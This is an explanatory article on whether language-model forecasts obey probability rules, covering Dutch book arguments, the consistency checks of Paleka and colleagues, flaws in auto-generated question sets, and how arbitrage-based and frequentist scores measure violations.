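# Do language model forecasts obey the rules of probability? Complement, conjunction and conditional-probability tests

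## What it means for forecasts to be coherent

A set of probabilities is coherent if they could all come from a single probability distribution. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s argued that a person's degrees of belief ought to be coherent. Researchers now apply this standard to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which will give a probability for almost any future event when asked.

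*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) illustrates incoherence with a forecaster who gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. If each probability is treated as a price, the forecaster considers 60 cents fair, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the party wins. A bettor can therefore sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20. Whichever party wins, the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents. If the forecaster had given each party a 40% chance, the bettor could have bought both tickets for 80 cents and collected $1.

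Either 60% would be a good forecast by itself, but the two are inconsistent with each other. We can find this error only by comparing the answers, and we can do so before the election.

### From the axioms to the checks

Probability theory rests on three axioms. Write P(A) for the probability of an event A. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* comes to this:

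1. Every probability lies between 0 and 1.
2. An event that must happen has probability 1.
3. If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

One rule that testers use involves the complement of A, which is the event that A does not happen. A and its complement cannot both happen, and one of them must, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. A forecaster who gives each of them a 60% chance breaks this rule.

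Monotonicity is the rule that if A implies B, A cannot be more probable than B. For example, rain in Paris before noon tomorrow cannot be more probable than rain in Paris tomorrow. The rule holds because, when A implies B, P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term cannot be negative. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tests language models using only monotonicity and the complement rule.

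A conjunction is the event "A and B", and a disjunction is the event "A or B". The conjunction implies both A and B, so by monotonicity it cannot be more probable than the less probable of the two. Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the overlap twice, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Since P(A or B) cannot exceed 1, P(A and B) must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. A coherent forecaster who gives 70% to one event and 60% to another must therefore give their conjunction a probability from 30% to 60%.

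The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B supposing that A happens. It is defined as P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero. Coherent forecasts of these three probabilities must therefore satisfy P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). For example, someone who gives a 50% chance of a recession, and a 40% chance of a rate cut if there is a recession, must give a 20% chance of both.

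A check pairs a logical relation between questions with the condition it imposes on their probabilities. A violation is how far a set of stated probabilities departs from that condition. Paleka and colleagues use ten checks, all built from the material above.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets, at a forecaster's own stated probabilities, that makes money for the other side whatever happens. Selling the forecaster both 60-cent tickets was one example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how to construct a Dutch book for a violation of each axiom. If a forecaster prices a ticket at $1.10, a bettor can sell it to them at a profit, since it can never pay more than a dollar. If the forecaster gives only 95% to something that must happen, the bettor can buy that ticket for 95 cents and collect the dollar.

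Suppose the forecaster breaks the third axiom by giving 20% to a win by the red party and 30% to a win by the blue party, but 40% to "red or blue wins". The bettor sells the forecaster the two separate tickets for 50 cents in all and buys the combined ticket for 40 cents. If either party wins, the combined ticket pays the dollar that the bettor owes. If neither wins, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 10 cents in every case. Each bet is fair by the forecaster's own probabilities, with an average gain of zero, but together they guarantee the forecaster a loss.

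A forecaster whose probabilities break the axioms is exposed to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. They showed that if the probabilities obey the axioms, no finite set of bets priced at those probabilities guarantees a loss. When all the prices come from one distribution, every bet has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of bets. Because the average is zero, the forecaster cannot lose money in every outcome.

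By de Finetti's theorem, stated probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that this equivalence makes the theorem useful for evaluating AI systems. If a search through all possible bets finds no sure profit, that set of answers is coherent, and no other test of the same answers could show otherwise. Asking more questions could still reveal incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that their measure of incoherence can only stay the same or rise as a tester adds events.

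Philosophers have long argued over whether the threat of a sure loss makes incoherent beliefs irrational. One objection is that a person can refuse to bet. Alan Hájek added that incoherent prices can also guarantee a gain, if the person is on the right side of the trades. These objections matter little here, because nobody is trading with the model. Andrews and Sarkar use the profit only to measure how far the answers are from coherence.

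Another old objection is stronger. Someone who cannot tell whether a hard mathematical statement is true may sensibly give it 50%, yet if it is a logical truth, a bettor can buy the ticket for 50 cents and be certain of a dollar. The strict standard counts that person as incoherent, though they have only failed to work out the mathematics. A check is therefore a fair test of a forecaster's reasoning only if the relation between the questions is easy to see. Checks based on "not", "and" and "if" mostly meet this condition, but those involving dozens of overlapping events are more debatable.

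### Coherent, accurate, calibrated

Coherence is about whether forecasts are consistent with each other, while accuracy is about whether they match what happens. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration as agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of about 70%, about 70% of them happen.

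A forecaster can be coherent and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book exists against this forecaster, because the answers all come from a single distribution, even though it is an absurd one. Similarly, suppose five candidates compete for one post, and a forecaster gives 100% to one who loses and 0% to the others. The forecasts correctly add up to 100%, but their Brier score is 0.4, which is worse than the 0.16 for a forecaster who knew nothing and gave each candidate 20%.

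A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass some of these checks. Giving 50% to every yes/no question satisfies the complement rule, stays within the bounds on conjunctions and respects monotonicity. It also scores 0.25 on every question, whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues raise this case against their own method. The forecaster fails the check on conditional probabilities, because 50% for one event and 50% for a second event given the first imply 25% for both, and the forecaster still says 50%. It also fails on a race between three candidates, whose chances add up to 150%. Paleka and colleagues expect it to be difficult to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world behind the answers. That seems right, but the forecaster with the 150% stock rise would pass all of them, so no number of checks can show that a coherent forecaster knows anything.

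Calibrated forecasts can also be incoherent. A model could give 25 answers of 60%, twenty of which form ten contradictory pairs, with an event and its complement at 60% each. Exactly ten of those twenty come true. If the other five events all happen, 15 of the 25 come true, which is 60%, so these answers are perfectly calibrated. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives a simpler example of what calibration can miss. A model that gets 40% of its answers right and attaches 40% confidence to each is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

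Paleka and colleagues give an example in *Pitfalls* that shows how coherence, calibration and accuracy differ. One of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred of those events happens. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and spreads the remaining 50% over the other 95, about half a percent each. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% events happens and none of the half-percent ones do. Both sets of forecasts add up to 100%, so both are coherent. The better-informed forecaster has the lower, and so better, Brier score, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

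### Why test without outcomes

The straightforward way to evaluate a forecaster is to ask about future events, wait for the outcomes, and score the answers. In *Pitfalls*, Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard but impractical, since it can take months or years. It isn't feasible for distant events, which are often the ones that matter for a decision. The *Consistency Checks* team therefore wrote 900 questions about events up to 2028 and turned them into 3,000 question sets. A question set is the group of linked questions that a tester puts to a model for one instance of a check.

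The common shortcut is backtesting, or asking a model about past events as though from an earlier date. But the training data may already describe what happened. Developers publish a cutoff date for that data, but the dates are imprecise. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally responded that it had no knowledge of later events. *Pitfalls* reports that when the model's instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. The paper acknowledges that this may have been a guess, because a visit was already under discussion in October.

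*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff does not reveal whether it memorized answers. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could be in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by enough for the usual comparison to flag them for memorization. This is likely because a model's legitimate knowledge is fresher for the period close to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone, however many there are, cannot separate memory from skill.

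Even slight memory of the outcomes distorts a backtest's result. In their model of leakage, a forecast that moves halfway from the value it would have without leakage to the true outcome gets three quarters of the improvement that full memorization would give, because halving the distance to the outcome leaves a quarter of the squared error. A tester who has an outside reference, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the outcomes, can still use a backtest by estimating the leakage and correcting for it. Their own estimates showed no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that the simple comparison had flagged as suspect.

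A coherence check needs only the answers and the logical relation between the questions. Andrews and Sarkar asked for probabilities of daily stock returns two, five and ten years ahead and could measure the incoherence at once. Memorized outcomes still matter a little. As they note, a model that had memorized every outcome would show no incoherence, so old questions can make a model look better than it is on this measure too. Testers can avoid this by using only questions that nobody can answer yet.

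### Answers and beliefs

Two contradictory answers do not prove that a model holds contradictory beliefs, or that it has beliefs in any serious sense. Andrews and Sarkar define coherence as a property of responses and leave open what the model believes, if anything. Matta and colleagues treat a violation as evidence against two assumptions taken together: that the model's underlying beliefs are coherent, and that the tester's method of extracting a probability measures them accurately. Which assumption failed hardly matters to a user who needs coherent probabilities, because the numbers are unfit for that purpose either way, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to understand or repair the model.

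A readout is a way of getting a probability from a model. A tester can ask the model to write down a number, look up the probability it assigns to "True" as its next word, or run the same question sixteen times and count how often each answer comes back. Counting relies on the large assumption that the spread of answers reflects uncertainty about the world, even though the spread comes directly from the random choice of words. Written numbers also vary by chance. Paleka and colleagues would not reject an election forecast because it came out at 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and they want measures of violation that tolerate gaps of that size.

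Matta and colleagues suggest rewording the question, without changing its meaning, as a partial test of whether a violation comes from the model's beliefs or from the readout. If the number barely changes and the violations persist, they attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs. If it varies widely, the readout is suspect. But in their own experiments, some readouts gave nearly the same number for every wording because they gave a number close to 100% for almost everything. Such stability doesn't show that a readout reflects the model's beliefs.

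## How sets of linked questions are written and asked

A coherence test can be run without knowing how events turned out, but it depends heavily on how its questions are worded. If an event and its supposed opposite can both happen, a coherent model will give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%, and the tester will record a violation caused by the questions rather than the model.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions in the output of systems that may become too good for humans to grade, including a chess engine and a model that forecasts events. Their forecasting questions were one sentence long. At the machine learning conference ICLR 2025, Paleka and colleagues presented a pipeline that automates the process and uses longer questions that spell out what counts as a Yes.

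### From one question to a question set

The pipeline starts from ordinary yes/no forecasting questions, called base questions. Each has a title, a body giving the exact criteria, and a date by which the answer will be known. The team collected more than 500 from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast events, and kept the 242 that passed a quality filter run by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

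They made other questions from news articles. A question based on a news report usually has the answer Yes, because newspapers mostly cover things that happened. To correct for this, they had GPT-4o swap in similar names, for example turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. This expanded 221 questions into 4,763. A model with internet access then looked up the answers. They threw out every question the model couldn't settle and every question where its answer disagreed with the original article, which left 2,621. They needed the answers only to compare coherence with accuracy.

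GPT-4o also wrote questions from scratch, given a topic, some tags such as "Brazil" or "NBA", and six sample questions to imitate. One example in the appendix, which appears to have been written this way, is whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before January 1, 2028. GPT-4o then filtered these questions too, checking that the title matched the body, the criteria were precise, and the question was about real events.

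Some checks need only one base question, but a conjunction needs two, and pairing questions at random produces absurd results. Paleka and colleagues give the example of what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. To avoid this, they had a model score 2,000 candidate combinations from 0 to 10 on whether anybody might want to know the answer, and kept the top 200 for each check. One sensible pair combined the energy law question with whether Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy before the same date.

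GPT-4o then wrote the combined question, which asks whether both of these things will occur before January 1, 2028, and lists them as (a) and (b). The instructions for this step warn about misleading wording such as "Will A happen or will B happen?", which sounds like a request to pick one, so a disjunction has to ask whether either will occur. The body is harder to write than the title because it must include every criterion from both original questions, which the model under test is not given. A program sets the date, normally the later of the two original dates.

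Pasting in both original questions and stating the logical operation would have been safer, but the team decided against it, partly because models might treat such an odd format differently from a normal question. They admit that only the newest models of the time could write the combined criteria correctly.

Another GPT-4o call then checks the finished set and rejects it if the logic is wrong. In this case, the combined question must resolve Yes exactly when both of the others do.

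Finally, the model under test receives each of the three questions in a separate query and returns a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives 20% to the American law and 60% to the Canadian policy. Any answer from 0% to 20% for the conjunction is coherent, and an answer of 25% is a violation. Most of the models went through 5,000 sets like this one, 500 for each of ten checks:

| Check | Questions in the set | Condition on the probabilities |
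|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; A in other words (A′) | P(A) = P(A′) |
| Consequence | A; B, where A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | P(A and B) is no more than the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and no less than 0 or P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | A; B; A or B | P(A or B) is no less than the larger of P(A) and P(B), and no more than 1 or P(A) + P(B) |
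| AndOr | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | A; B and not A; A or B | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Cond | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CondCond | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| ExpEvidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

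The Consequence, And and Or tests allow a range of answers, so a careless forecaster will often pass them by luck. The other seven require an exact equality.

### The 2028 benchmark

Paleka and colleagues used the same pipeline to build a test of long-range forecasting. They prompted GPT-4o to write questions about events before January 1, 2028, and told it that the current date was October 1, 2024, to keep it from writing about events that had already happened since its training data ended. The 900 questions that passed the filter yielded 300 sets for each of the ten checks. Examples include whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union and whether Australia's GDP will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row.

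Leaking these questions into a model's training data does less harm than it would with most benchmarks, because there are no answers to leak. Someone could still train a model specifically to pass these 3,000 sets, so the team suggests keeping some of them secret in a future version. The team describes the benchmark as a working prototype and ran only one forecaster on it, a version of GPT-4o that reasons before answering.

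The benchmark also gets easier over time. The Australian question covers just over three years, so a single weak year would probably settle it as No. A model tested in late 2026 may already know the answers to questions like this, so its score wouldn't be comparable with GPT-4o's 2024 score.

### When the fault is in the question

Some of the paper's own examples contain mistakes. One Metaculus question asks in its title whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but its body accepts a landing up to December 31, 2030. Suppose a coherent forecaster gives a first landing a 5% chance of happening before 2030 and a 4% chance of happening during 2030. Going by the body, the forecaster answers 9%. If the negation follows the title and asks whether SpaceX will fail to land people on Mars before 2030, the forecaster should answer 95%. The two answers add up to 104%, so the check records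 a violation. A forecaster with the same beliefs who read only the titles would answer 5% and 95%, and would pass.

The body of one example question, about farming, contradicts itself. It asks whether India will report a successful winter harvest, but defines success first as matching the five-year average and then as beating it by at least 5%. A harvest 2% above average would be successful by the first definition but not by the second. GPT-4o copied the contradiction into a new version about Pakistan.

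The deadline in a question's text can also differ from its stored resolution date. The body of a question about a Russian Moon landing gives a deadline of January 1, 2030, but the stored date is almost a year later. It's unclear whether this could have affected the models' forecasts, because one part of the paper's appendix says that the models received only the title and body, while another part includes the dates in their input.

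A conditional question becomes void if its condition turns out to be false. One set asks whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, first given that the Democrats win a majority in the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterms, and then given that they don't. Since the election in November 2026, one of those two questions has been void and will never have an answer. This isn't a problem by itself, because the scoring cancels any bet on a void question, and the ExpEvidence condition gives the void question no weight once the forecaster is sure who won.

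A conditional question should be void if its condition isn't met, but a badly written one could resolve to No instead. Many of the base questions end with a clause saying that the answer is No if the criteria aren't met. If GPT-4o added a similar clause to a conditional question, it would turn "B given A" into "A and B". Suppose a coherent forecaster gives A a 50% chance, and B a 40% chance if A happens. The forecaster would correctly answer 20% to both the miswritten question and the conjunction. The Cond check would multiply 50% by 20%, get 10%, and report a violation because the forecaster gave the conjunction 20%.

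The instructions given to the tested model can be wrong too. The prompt for models that reason before answering, as printed in the appendix, includes the backwards instruction that if it is "unlikely the question resolves NO, the probability should be small". Most models probably answered as intended, but one that followed the instruction literally would have given low probabilities to likely events.

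### How much verification helps

The verification step catches some subtle errors. Under its instructions for the Consequence check, the verifier should reject the claim that if half the world's people live in Asia by 2050, Asia must have at least 3 billion residents, because this assumes a world population of at least 6 billion. But under the same instructions, it should accept the claim that a computer that can receive emails must be connected to the internet, which isn't true of a computer on a closed office network. GPT-4o also wrote the sets it checked, so a misunderstanding that led it to write a bad question could also lead it to approve that question. Paleka and colleagues put the error rate of their outcome labels below 5%, but they give no such figure for the logic of their question sets.

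A model may be a poor judge of negation in particular. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with and without a "not" inserted. Among questions it had originally answered correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer despite the "not" about half the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time. These are odd factual questions, and a verifier has the easier job of comparing two versions side by side, but the result is still a reason to have people check a sample of the negations. A model could also fail a complement check by overlooking the "not". It would then give an event and its complement similar probabilities, and the score would not distinguish this mistake from bad reasoning about the event.

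Question writing has improved since 2024. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used agents that search the web while they write. Without the search, models tended to write plausible questions with false premises, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when it had already been postponed to 2026. Separate agents then judged each question's quality, its ambiguity, and whether it could be resolved. After this screening and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained. An expert reviewed 100 of these and found three that should be annulled, giving an estimated annulment rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. In a separate review, forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

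Those figures are for single questions. With a 4% fault rate, about 8% of sets built from two base questions would contain a faulty question, before counting errors made in combining them. That is too few to explain why the 2024 models failed several checks half the time or more. But if a model fails only 5% of the time, most of its recorded violations could be errors in the test.

### Fixing the logic in advance

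A tester can avoid most of this by building every question from one quantity. Andrews and Sarkar divide a stock's return on a given day into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below zero. The ranges form a partition, meaning that the return must fall in exactly one of them. Each combination of ranges is an event, and there are 14 events after excluding the empty combination and the combination of all four. A template produces the questions, changing "falls in" to "does not fall in" for a complement. Nobody has to judge whether two questions are opposites, and the tester can examine all the relations among the 14 answers together instead of one at a time.

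*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also defines its events as subsets of a fixed list of possibilities. It tests complements, monotonicity, and whether a model gives the same probability to an event when it is described in two different ways.

This test is narrow, and Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that results on stock returns aren't direct evidence about other subjects. Many people ask chatbots about elections and wars, but few ask whether a standardized return will fall in a particular range. For questions about returns up to ten years ahead, there was also a problem with the wording. The company might no longer be listed by then, so none of the four ranges would occur and their probabilities needn't add up to 100%. Andrews and Sarkar had to add a clause telling the model to assume that the stock survives.

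Strict logical checks also miss forecasts that are coherent but implausible. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance that it invades Austria at 7%. These forecasts respect monotonicity, but they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria. To catch such cases, the company groups existing questions by theme and has a model revise forecasts that don't fit together. This requires no new questions and finds problems that none of the ten checks would. But the results depend on the reviewing model's judgments about the world and on how carefully it makes the revisions. In eight revisions, the model recorded a different number from the one it had reached in its reasoning.

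### Why each question gets its own session

Paleka and colleagues ask each question separately, as do Andrews and Sarkar, so that the model can't see the related questions or its earlier answers. Andrews and Sarkar do this to imitate ordinary use, where different people ask related questions in separate conversations.

Whether linked questions are asked together or separately makes a large difference. When all 14 questions were put into a single query, the incoherence of the main test model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, almost disappeared. A model that has just given an event 30% can get the complement right by subtraction, without having a settled view of the event. A shared session therefore tests whether a model can keep its answers consistent when it can see them all. Separate sessions test whether its answers are consistent when it can't see the others, which is harder and a better guide to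 how far a single answer can be trusted. When someone needs a whole set of forecasts for one decision, it is still better to ask for them together.

Asking linked questions in separate sessions adds noise. The answers vary from run to run, and the model can't adjust them to match each other, so even a model with a coherent view of the world will rarely give probabilities that are exactly consistent.

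## How violations are scored

Nearly every question set shows some violation, so a tester has to measure how large it is. The simplest measure is the absolute gap between the two sides of the condition. If a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its complement, the answers total 110% instead of 100%, and the gap is 0.10. Fluri and colleagues mostly used measures of this kind, with a separate formula for each check, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

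Paleka and colleagues see two problems with this. One is that answers of 50% and 60% for an event and its complement get the same score as answers of 89% and 1%, because both totals are 10 points away from 100%. The first pair implies that the event's chance is either 50% or 40%. The second implies that the chance of the event not happening is either 11% or 1%, so an insurer relying on those answers could misjudge the risk by a factor of eleven.

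Gaps from different checks also can't sensibly be added together. The AndOr check adds and subtracts four answers, so it picks up more random error than the complement check, which uses only two. The Cond check multiplies probabilities, so its gaps are tiny when the events are unlikely. Suppose a model gives A a 5% chance, B given A a 10% chance, and both together a 2% chance. The last answer is four times what the first two imply, but the gap is only 0.015.

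### Profit against a market maker

Paleka and colleagues score every violation by the profit that a trader could make from it. They calculate this profit using a logarithmic market maker, a scheme from the economist Robin Hanson in which prices move as people trade. If prices were fixed, the trader could repeat the winning bets forever and the profit would be infinite. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r receives log r − log p dollars if the event happens, and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) dollars if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. A negative amount is a loss. For example, moving a price from 60% to 50% costs the trader 18 cents if the event happens and earns 22 cents if it doesn't.

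The market maker's opening prices are the model's stated probabilities. The trader knows how the questions are related but not how they will turn out, and sets a new price for every question in the set to make the payment in the worst possible outcome as large as possible. That payment is the log-market arbitrage score, which is zero if the forecasts are coherent.

For an event and its complement, the score has an exact formula. Let the stated probabilities be p for A and q for not A. The trader's final prices must be coherent, or there would still be a sure profit to take, so they are r and 1 − r. If A happens, the trader receives log r − log p on the question about A. The question about not A resolves No, which pays log r − log(1 − q). The total is

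2 log r − log(p(1 − q)).

If A doesn't happen, the total is

2 log(1 − r) − log((1 − p)q).

Raising r increases one total and reduces the other, so the worst outcome pays the most when they are equal. This happens when r = √(p(1 − q)) / (√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)). Putting that value into either total gives the score:

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

When both answers are 60%, the trader moves both prices to 50%. Whatever happens, the trader loses 18.2 cents on one question and earns 22.3 cents on the other, for a sure profit of 4.1 cents, or a score of 0.041. Answers of 50% and 60% score 0.010, while 89% and 1% score 0.057, although both pairs have the same absolute gap. The score grows roughly with the square of the gap, so small gaps count for very little. Answers of 50% and 51%, for example, score only 0.0001.

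The market maker's payments are also differences in the logarithmic score, which measures a forecaster's accuracy by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A violation of 0.041 therefore means that someone who answered 50% and 50% would outscore the model by 0.041 in total, regardless of the outcome.

The paraphrase check uses the same formula with 1 − q replaced by q. If a model gives 70% to a question and 40% to a paraphrase of it, the trader can guarantee a profit of at most 0.095, by moving both prices to 55.5%. Moving both to any price between 52.9% and 57.6% guarantees some profit.

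The formula for the Cond check compares P(A) × P(B given A) with the direct forecast of "A and B" as if the two were forecasts for paraphrases of the same question. In the earlier recession example, coherence required a 20% chance of both a recession and a rate cut, so a model that answered 30% would score 0.013. The algebra is unwieldy for most of the other checks, so a program finds the score numerically. It moves the prices in small steps that raise the trader's profit equally in every possible outcome, and stops when no such step remains.

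### Deciding what counts as a failure

Paleka and colleagues count a question set as failed if its score is 0.01 or more. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster whose chances for the two main parties in a US presidential election add up to 110%. The threshold is a judgment about how much inconsistency to tolerate, and it is stricter for extreme probabilities. Near 50%, a complement pair fails when its sum is about ten points away from 100%. A three-point gap is enough if the model gives A a 1% chance and not-A 96%, which scores 0.0103.

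Some clear contradictions pass. In the earlier example about AI laws, a forecast that gives the American law a 20% chance but both measures together a 25% chance scores only 0.0036.

Their other measure, the frequentist metric, starts from noise instead of profit. Imagine a forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world, who runs it n times and reports how often an event happened. If the true probability is p, the report has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Separate reports on an event and its complement will therefore rarely add up to exactly 100%. The metric compares the model's gap with the typical size of this random error:

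v = |p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001).

The formula leaves out n so that the metric doesn't depend on it. The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model answers exactly 0 or 1.

For answers of 50% and 59%, the gap is 0.09 and the denominator is √(0.25 + 0.2419 + 0.001), or about 0.702. This gives v = 0.128, just below the threshold of 0.129, so the pair passes. Answers of 50% and 60% give 0.143 and fail. The threshold is 2.58 × 1/√n with n set to 400, or 2.58 × 0.05. The factor is 2.58 because 99% of normally distributed errors fall within 2.58 standard deviations.

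Paleka and colleagues chose 400 so that the metric would reject roughly the same forecasts as the log-market score, not as an estimate of any real model's noise. They leave measuring each model's noise to future work. A failure may therefore be due to noise. If a model's answers vary more from run to run than the imaginary forecaster's, it will fail more than 1% of the time even if its average answers are coherent.

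The noise floor is the violation that a coherent but noisy forecaster would show. It is above zero for all of these measures because gaps in either direction count as violations and can't cancel out. For the forecaster with 400 simulations, complement pairs near 50% would have an average log-market score of about 0.001. Only the part of a model's average score above its noise floor is evidence of incoherence.

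The two measures usually agree on which sets fail, but not when a score is close to the threshold. Suppose a model gives 20% to A, 20% to "B but not A", and 50% to "A or B". The frequentist metric is 0.132, which fails, while the log-market score is 0.0086, which passes. A model that favors round numbers will produce many ten-point gaps like this one. This may partly explain why OpenAI's o1-mini failed 60% of one group of But sets by the log-market score and 79% by the frequentist metric.

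### Guaranteed profit per unit staked

Andrews and Sarkar keep the bookmaker's prices fixed and instead limit the bettor's total stakes to $1, counting bets both for and against events. Their measure, which Andrews had proposed in *Revealed Rationality*, is the largest sure profit the bettor can make within that limit.

The calculation starts with the atoms, which are the most detailed outcomes the questions can distinguish. Questions about a recession and a rate cut give four atoms: both, only a recession, only a rate cut, and neither. The incidence matrix M has a row for each event and a column for each atom. An entry is 1 if the event happens in that atom and 0 if it doesn't, so the row for the recession is 1, 1, 0, 0.

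A bet with stake b at price p costs b × p and pays b if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The bettor's total profit in atom j is therefore

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

The bettor chooses stakes to make the smallest of these profits as large as possible, but the absolute values of the stakes can total at most 1. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve exactly.

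If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its complement, the bettor does best by selling half a ticket on each. Each half brings in 30 cents, and the bettor pays out 50 cents whichever event happens. The profit is 10 cents, so the score is 0.10. The same prices gave a profit of 20 cents in the opening example because the bettor sold a whole ticket on each event.

This score is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. If the model gives 60% to both an event and its complement, the nearest coherent forecast is 50% and 50%, which changes each answer by 0.10.

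The guaranteed profit can't exceed this distance. Suppose some coherent forecast is within d of the stated probability for every event. If that forecast were right, each bet would gain at most d per dollar staked on average, so stakes totaling $1 would gain at most d on average. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than the average profit, so it is also at most d.

The profit also can't be smaller than the distance. Suppose an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the atoms to minimize the bettor's average profit. For any given bet, the lowest possible average is the profit in the bettor's worst atom. By the minimax theorem, the bettor's best result is the same if the opponent chooses first. The bettor then stakes the whole dollar on the event whose price is furthest from its probability under the opponent's distribution, and gains that difference on average. The opponent therefore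 chooses the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible, which is the nearest coherent forecast.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's stock tests, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges total 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability for the wide range. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes 0.0334 / 3, or 0.0111, whatever the stock does. The nearest coherent forecast raises both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowers the wide one by the same amount.

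Because the score is a distance, we can also calculate how much violation rounding can cause. Andrews and Sarkar asked for answers to four decimal places. Rounding to four places moves an answer by at most 0.00005, so rounding alone can't give a coherent model a higher score than that. For a model that rounded to the nearest 5%, the limit would be 0.025, more than twice the score in the stock example.

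### Comparing the measures

The measures disagree about which contradictions are worst, even for a single event and its complement:

| Answers for A and not A | Absolute gap | Log-market score | Frequentist metric | Guaranteed profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.05 |
| 89% and 1% | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 | 0.05 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.288 | 0.10 |

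For a complement pair, the guaranteed profit is half the absolute gap, so it also counts a gap near 0 or 1 the same as an equal gap near 0.5, which is the property Paleka and colleagues objected to. This matters little to someone placing bets of a fixed size, who loses as much from a ten-point error at 90% as at 50%, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to reinforce a dam, because confusing 1% with 11% is then far worse than confusing 40% with 50%.

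The log-market score's sensitivity comes from the logarithm, not from the use of a market maker. Paleka and colleagues' definition also works with other scoring rules, and under the Brier score, the 50% and 60% pair and the 89% and 1% pair would both score 0.005. The logarithm also makes the score infinite if a model answers 0% to both an event and its complement, and one such set would make the average infinite unless the tester capped it. The guaranteed profit for the same answers is 0.5.

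Multiple contradictions add up in the log-market score but not in the guaranteed profit. If a model gives 60% to each of two unrelated events and 60% to each complement, the log-market score for all four answers is 0.082, twice the score for one pair. The guaranteed profit stays at 0.10 because the bettor gains nothing by splitting the dollar between the two pairs. The guaranteed profit therefore measures how large the largest correction must be, but not how many answers need correcting.

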